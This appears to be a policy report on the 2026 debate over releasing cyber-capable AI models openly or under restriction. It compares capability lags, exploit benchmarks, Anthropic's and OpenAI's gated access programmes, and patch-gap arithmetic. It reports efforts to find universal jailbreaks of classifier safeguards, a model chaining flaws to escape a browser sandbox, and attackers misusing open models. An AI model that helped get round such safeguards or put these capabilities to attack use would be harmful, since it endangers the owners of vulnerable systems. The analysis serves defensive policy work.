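When developers of the web browser Firefox fix a security flaw, the fix appears in the browser's public code before users receive the update. Until users update, anyone who can work out the flaw from the fix can attack them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

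An American or Chinese intelligence service gains almost nothing from published weights, because it employs people who can do the same work and its country's developers have models at least as good. The weights are a great help to a small criminal group with no specialists and no model of its own. Such a group previously had to hire an expert or use a hosted model, whose developer might have noticed the misuse and closed the account.

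Some states fall between these two cases. Zhang recalls that in February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can at least watch for such a programme among its customers and ban it, but the publisher of an equally capable open model can't. An open release may therefore affect security between states more by helping countries well behind the leaders than by helping the publisher's main rival.

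Marginal risk is harder to measure than to define, because people have to agree on what to compare the new model with. Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. They warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable. A developer that compares its model only with last month's best open model will usually find that its model adds little risk, and the next developer can use the new model as its baseline.

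### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag of open-weight models is the time they take to match what closed models can already do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag in days by finding when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high as each open model on the Progress Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

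Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

In Raschka's older figures, the gap does not narrow steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

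Other researchers have found longer lags. Özcan and colleagues report that Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later used outside data to put it at four to eight months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's composite score and found an average lag of four months since January. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

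Hacking ability should be measured separately, because a model can be close to the frontier in general but further behind at breaking into computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated computer networks where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. One of these networks has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

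On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From this and similar results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no human defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so these may be slightly closer to the closed ones than the estimate suggests.

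In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's composite cyber score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out a few weeks later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, on three new, better-defended simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

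| Source | Date of estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
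| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Amazon's Ergo | 6 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on three simulated networks | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release to Kimi's weights |

### Why the figures differ

The measured gap between two models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On a test CAISI had kept private, which required rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. A test can't show much of a gap if every good model nearly completes it, and developers may have unintentionally trained on public tests.

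This is also a problem for comparisons over several years. SemiAnalysis judges the open models of 2023 by four tests that defined the frontier at the time. These tests consist mostly of simple questions, on which today's models would get nearly the same scores.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by a day each day until a developer publishes a better open model, and then it drops. Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ by a month for this reason alone, while Edwards and Emberson's average smooths out the rises and falls. Barry's estimate came just before one of the drops.

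A third difference is the choice of closed model. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it publicly released Fable 5, so comparisons with publicly available models can miss weeks or months of a leader's advantage. They miss even more if a company never sells its best model. A government that wants to know how far a rival is behind its own best laboratory should therefore expect a longer lag than Raschka's, though nobody outside the laboratories can say how much longer.

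A restriction imposed elsewhere stays effective for roughly as long as the lag. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only from June, but its terms didn't bind Moonshot, and by November anyone with enough computing power could download a Moonshot model that performed about as well on AISI's three networks. If the lag is short partly because Chinese developers distil American models, selling those models also makes restrictions fail sooner.

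### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos?

In June, Mallett (2026) made a stronger claim about GLM-5.2 in *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*, writing that China had "finally caught up" with Mythos on cybersecurity, but didn't name a test. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, attributed the comparison to Wall Street Journal reporting and to tests by the security company Semgrep.

Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test of one type of flaw, in which a website lets a user open records that belong to somebody else. Semgrep scored each model by

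F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's reported flaws that were real and R is the share of the real flaws that it reported. GLM-5.2 scored 39% at a cost of about 17 cents per flaw found, while Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code scored 32%. Semgrep's own system, which surrounds a model with purpose-built software, scored 53% to 61%.

Despite its title, Semgrep's article compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus models, not Mythos. Another security company, Graphistry, found that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, while Claude Opus solved 35 with the help of Graphistry's own software. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reasonably concludes that GLM-5.2 is a serious tool for analysing flaws, but that the results don't prove it equals Mythos at turning flaws into attacks.

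CAISI tested both models, and Mythos Preview scored much higher than GLM-5.2. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. On a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 39.3% and 65.6%. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off, so these scores reflect ability rather than willingness to help.

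The claim was therefore wrong about GLM-5.2, except perhaps about its ability to find some kinds of flaw. The next model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder. A version of the claim had become true of an open Chinese model by the time AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that dismissed the June headlines would have been right on the evidence, but it would have had about five months to prepare for such a model.

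### What developers do before they publish

A developer can't correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, so it has to look for the danger beforehand. Testing only the unmodified model isn't enough, because someone will alter it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers remove the safeguards and retrain copies for harmful tasks, to find out how much a determined attacker could get from the weights.

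OpenAI used this approach before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Zhang reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for dangerous biology. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological risks, but it published the weights anyway. Comparable open models were already available, which strengthened the case that the added risk would be small. In this way, each open release becomes part of the baseline for assessing the next.

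Z.ai chose a staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Wider access and an API followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. It had good reason for caution, because GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% in Z.ai's own tests on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Barry nevertheless put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a wider set of tests, so its win on one benchmark is weak evidence about the overall lag.

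Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's unusually frank account of how it measured the model's ability to write exploits and deliberately reduced it. Removing cyberattack material from the training data cut a hacking score from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. AISI's later result suggests that this was enough to match a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

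Removing dangerous material from training data is still one of the better methods available. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which such material was much harder to teach to models initially trained without it than to models with safeguards added after training. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information while using the model, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities.

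Filtering may have protected Kimi K3.1 Pro less than those studies suggest. Maier says the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so Moonshot probably filtered only the later stages. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

Moonshot also released the model before its weights, offering K3.1 Pro through its API on October 23 and promising the weights by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). During those twelve days the company could watch how people used the model and could have withheld the weights if it had found something alarming. But twelve days isn't long for outside testers. AISI published its results on December 8, nearly five weeks after the weights came out.

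### The 2026 frameworks

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 turns these precautions into a general procedure. A developer considers where people could use the model, who might misuse it, and what an attacker could make it do. It then judges whether the combined danger is more than society could absorb, in which case the model has crossed a threshold. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be acceptable next year, once defences have improved.

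The developer then classifies the model as green, yellow or red. It can publish a green model with ordinary precautions. It stages or restricts the release of a yellow model, perhaps offering hosted access first, and suspends the release of a red one. The framework tolerates less risk from open models than from hosted ones, because a hosted model's developer can still step in later. It reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones and requires much less for those well behind.

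The framework's weak point is that the developer makes the judgement. It has no formula for combining the four considerations, and Z.ai, which helped to write it, has a commercial interest in publishing. The framework also leaves out the danger of losing control of an AI system, on the stated grounds that there was no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse.

In June 2026, Zhang proposed that developers specify which attackers they are worried about before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test might then measure what a small group with $50,000 and no biologists could do in six months. This would make statements about marginal risk much easier to compare, since two developers who disagree may have had different attackers in mind.

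Both proposals are voluntary. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain frontier models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, it doesn't cover open ones. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly, and this is still true.

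### The case against open release

Opponents of open release often cite the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's Llama models in breach of their licence. This is good evidence that a licence won't stop a military from using a model, but much weaker evidence that Llama made the Chinese military more capable, because using a model in a project doesn't show that the project worked or that the military had no alternative. Chinese military researchers also distilled OpenAI's closed models, so keeping the weights private wouldn't have completely prevented them from making use of American models.

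The stronger argument is that nobody can recall published weights, so any way to misuse the model that is discovered later also applies to the copies already released. This argument doesn't depend on any particular case of misuse, and most supporters of open release accept that the weights can't be recalled.

There is some evidence of actual harm. Axios reported that in August researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Lee's Firefox experiment also shows that an open model can help attackers at a low price. But neither shows how much attackers would have achieved by using a hosted model under a false name.

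The security problems of "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, are hard to attribute to open weights. Lambert (2026) thought the cyber risks of AI began to materialise then, and he reconsidered the part open models play in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* But The Next Web reported at the time that researchers had used closed models from OpenAI and Google to find some of the most serious flaws, which were in the programming language PHP.

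### The case for open release

Supporters of open release reply first that outsiders can examine an open model properly. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers without asking Z.ai. A Chinese government institute can't do the same with Mythos. An open release is also the most convincing demonstration of capability, because a rival can test the model for as long as it likes, but it doesn't show what else the developer has. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, as saying it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models.

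Publishing the weights also gives defenders access that no foreign company can refuse them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Chinese hospitals and banks shut out of Glasswing could use open models instead. Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

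The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can use open models in an emergency, but attackers pay the same low prices. In The Next Web, Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Tse and colleagues accept that open release reduces risk overall only if defenders adapt faster than attackers, and nobody has yet measured which group gains more.

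A simpler argument for publishing weights is resilience. When the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's top models in June, foreign customers had no way to keep using them, which is good evidence that hosted access carries a political risk. A company or government that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever happens to its relations with the developer's country. This argument will appeal most to countries without a leading developer of their own.

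### Why China publishes

Open release also helps Chinese developers enter markets where American companies are better known. GLM-5.2 rivals Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and costs roughly half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Businesses that want to avoid expensive American models may build on Chinese ones, as the American company behind Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. If enough do, much of the world's software will depend on Chinese models, and engineers everywhere will learn to work with them.

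Publishing model weights could bring Beijing commercial sales, technical standards that suit Chinese companies, and goodwill in countries annoyed by American restrictions. Any political slant or hidden flaws in a model would spread with it, although users can examine the weights and retrain the model. American officials see the attraction too. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 a senior White House adviser signalled support for making the United States the leader in open-weight AI. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is still about three months behind the best Chinese one.

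The evidence that China gains political influence this way is weaker than the evidence that people use its models. Axios says only that open models could make China's AI industry more attractive abroad. Any influence is also limited because Beijing can't threaten to switch off a model that a foreign company runs on its own computers, as a government could with a hosted service. It could stop its developers from publishing the next model, and its proposed export restrictions might cover models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But using this power would give foreign companies the same reason to distrust Chinese models that Washington gave them to distrust American ones.

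## The time restricted release buys for defenders

A restricted release gives defenders only a temporary head start, because other developers catch up. The head start is the time defenders have a capability before attackers get a comparable one by any route. Anthropic gave this head start as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how often the model could turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. The researchers ran the test without Firefox's sandbox, which confines code running in the browser, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw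 to take over a computer. In a separate case, the model escaped a browser's sandbox by chaining four flaws together.

The search for unknown flaws was simple. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model rated most likely to contain interesting flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

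Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to write exploits. Engineers with no formal security training asked it for one in the evening and had it the next morning.

More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic couldn't describe them without helping attackers. For some, it published a hash of its report, a short string computed from the report that can't be used to reconstruct it. Once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that it matches the hash. This partly addresses Green and Long's problem of how to prove a capability without helping a rival counter it. But until the report comes out, the hash proves only that Anthropic has a file, which could be empty, as Carlini and colleagues concede.

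### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After using up the credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

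On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

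A week later Anthropic gave Glasswing's members Mythos 5 and released Fable 5, the version with classifiers, to everyone else. Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody tried to evade them in those tests. In a separate exercise, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic doubts that it can rule out universal jailbreaks completely, but hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

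In August Anthropic began offering defenders the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to it. A company can have the model scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but it can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than letting people steer the model themselves. Some risk remains, because a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it.

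On October 6 Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Any security team can apply to the programme. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current model in the series costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price in April.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI let in many more people from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February, verifies a user's identity and then relaxes the model's safeguards for security work. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work. On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, it said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It gave the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse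 software without the source code.

OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That reads like a criticism of Glasswing, although OpenAI didn't name it.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access available in May. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw. For a verified defender, it writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to practise on, but won't attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will attack the live site, so OpenAI limited it to defenders of critical infrastructure and monitored them more closely. OpenAI said this version wasn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only less likely to refuse.

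How often a model refuses requests makes a large difference to how much security work it completes. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, a later version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of advanced security requests, while the standard model completed 1.5%, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Anyone who could defeat the standard model's safeguards might therefore gain a great deal, even without access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

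OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak, a wider initiative that Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* describes as a competitor to Glasswing. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that Daybreak had separate Blue and Red tiers by August. By then OpenAI was also putting its models into other companies' security products. It has since committed $1 billion to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which subsidises access for organisations that protect essential services.

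OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a much stronger model on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at first gave access only to selected customers in the Red tier.

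### How a head start reduces exposure

After a model finds a flaw in software, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the software's maker, the maker has to write and test a fix, and the people who run the software have to install it before they are protected. A head start helps to the extent that they all finish these steps before attackers have a comparable model.

Suppose the share of systems still exposed falls as

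e^(−T/τ),

where T is the head start and τ is the average time before a system gets its fix. If τ is three months, a three-month head start leaves about 37% of systems exposed and a six-month one leaves about 14%. These numbers are illustrative. The formula depends only on the ratio of T to τ, so halving the time it takes to fix systems does as much good as doubling the head start. A government that can't persuade developers to withhold a model for longer could pay for faster repairs instead.

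The formula assumes that defenders find every flaw. If they find and report only a share f, the exposed share becomes

1 − f × (1 − e^(−T/τ)).

With f at one half, a six-month head start leaves 57% exposed instead of 14%, and even an endless one leaves 50%.

The real head start depends on the attacker. A few contractors had unauthorised access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks that spring. In late April, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and AISI later grouped it with Mythos as well ahead of the previous trend. Attackers who needed a model without a developer's safeguards probably had to wait until November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. The table ends the head start on that date and again sets τ at three months.

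| When defenders got access | Head start | Share left exposed (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| April 7, first Glasswing partners | 211 days | 10% |
| June 2, Glasswing's expansion | 155 days | 18% |
| August 21, scans by Mythos 5 | 75 days | 44% |
| October 6, three-level programme | 29 days | 73% |

Defenders who joined later were better off than this suggests, because they could install fixes that earlier partners had produced. But the head start for a typical company was much shorter than seven months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot published one in five months.

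### How many flaws did anyone fix?

By May 22, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

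Mozilla's result is the best evidence that a head start can work, because it counts flaws fixed, while most of the partners' other figures count flaws found. Outsiders couldn't yet check those other figures, because coordinated disclosure usually keeps details private for up to 90 days.

The record for open-source software is more detailed and much less encouraging. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and foundations that maintain open-source projects, who had patched 75. It noted that most reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Five months later, Anthropic (2026) published the following totals for flaws of every severity.

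| Stage | Flaws by November 2, 2026 | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. If they had held the reports for three months on average, which is a guess, that rate would imply a τ of about 23 months, and a seven-month head start would leave 73% of the reported flaws unpatched. The true rate is probably higher, because Anthropic misses some patches and sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, so some of them describe flaws that aren't real. Still, τ would have to be several times shorter to approach the three months in the example, and this estimate covers only the time to write fixes, which people then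 have to install.

Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. If two weeks were typical of all serious flaws, hardly any reports from the summer would still have been open in November.

Companies that fix their own code are much faster because they have paid staff and don't have to persuade a stranger to accept a change. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. The head start therefore helped a company like Mozilla far more than a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of businesses depend on.

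Fixes also affect states that collect unknown flaws for spying or sabotage. Any foreign or American agency that had been saving the OpenBSD flaw lost it when the maintainers released a patch. With 629 patches in open-source software, plus whatever the partners fixed privately, nobody outside those agencies can tell how much they have lost because of Glasswing. During the head start, few people can use the model to attack. Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, which would do little to calm the Chinese officials who feared its use against them.

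### Was the danger overstated?

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and complains that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that the test networks were undefended and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concludes that Mythos could attack small, weakly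 defended networks once inside, but that its performance against good defences was still unknown.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version solved the same network in six of ten attempts, and a second network that no model had solved before in three of ten. So the capability was real and improved quickly, but these tests measure attacks on networks, while Schneier was talking about finding flaws in software.

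Anthropic partly agrees with him on that subject. Carlini and colleagues write that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, and that companies could find hundreds more with the models already on sale. They were worried instead about models writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. Press reports that treated Mythos as the first model able to find serious flaws were wrong, and Anthropic's emphasis on thousands of discoveries made that mistake easy to make.

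Anthropic also seems to have overrated the severity of the flaws it found. In April it reported that outside experts agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same set.

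Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, and he thinks AI tools are valuable for finding them. He also complains that Anthropic's records are inconsistent. Its dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Eighteen of the flaws in the ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that a long reporting queue wastes some of the head start.

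### Who was left out

Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies with good security teams. Small firms, local hospitals and most foreign organisations had to wait, and Chinese ones had no prospect of joining. Three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI, according to CyberScoop.

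Anthropic's choice of members is easier to defend than it looks from the list of names. A small hospital doesn't write its own operating system or browser, so it gains more when Microsoft fixes Windows than it would from using Mythos itself. But the hospital benefits only if it installs the fix, and the arrangement doesn't help with specialised software whose maker isn't a member.

Open-source maintainers, by contrast, already had more reports than they could handle. In April, Anthropic set aside 25 times as much in model credits as it donated in cash. Credits can't buy volunteers more free time, although a model can draft a patch or sort duplicate reports. Anthropic's later $35 million fund for open-source security also consists of credits, but it pays for patching as well as scanning. By June the company said it wanted to shift its help steadily from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing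 them.

### When a fix gives away the flaw

GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed that attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix. Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. By April, Mythos Preview could do it without help, starting from a flaw's public identifier and the code change that fixed it. One exploit, which gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, took half a day and cost under $1,000.

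Defenders can therefore have a six-month head start to find a flaw but only a few hours to install its fix. Companies that run their software on their own servers can repair it before outsiders notice. Outsiders can see fixes to software that millions of people install for themselves, and open-source projects usually make each change in public. Carlini and colleagues advise makers to release security fixes sooner and users to turn on automatic updates. Otherwise, a burst of fixes from Glasswing could temporarily leave people who update slowly worse off.

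PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, provided a test in October. Researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in it. Word of the flaws leaked early, and the project released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

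With a τ of three months, those five days would have protected about 5% of websites. Cutting exposure to 14% in that time would have required a τ of two and a half days. Perhaps website owners were unusually quick because of the publicity, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit in practice. Either way, the months of restriction on Mythos and GPT-5.6-Cyber had little effect. Researchers found the flaws with AI, and once the news was out, the outcome depended on how fast people updated their servers.

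### What attackers were doing by late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

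The timing of the rise is consistent with a head start that ran out in the autumn, but the details fit that explanation less well. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Attackers who get in through weak passwords and old, unpatched software don't need a model like Mythos, and Glasswing's search for unknown flaws does little to stop them. The rise also began before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so weaker models must have been enough for many of these attacks.

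Nobody can know how the autumn would have gone if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April. Attackers would probably have had an easier time, at least until Anthropic built better safeguards. But the surge counts against the idea that a few months of restricted access to one model could prepare the world for what followed.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool for making software safer. The comparison is less reassuring because AI models are improving faster than fuzzers did. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then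 exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

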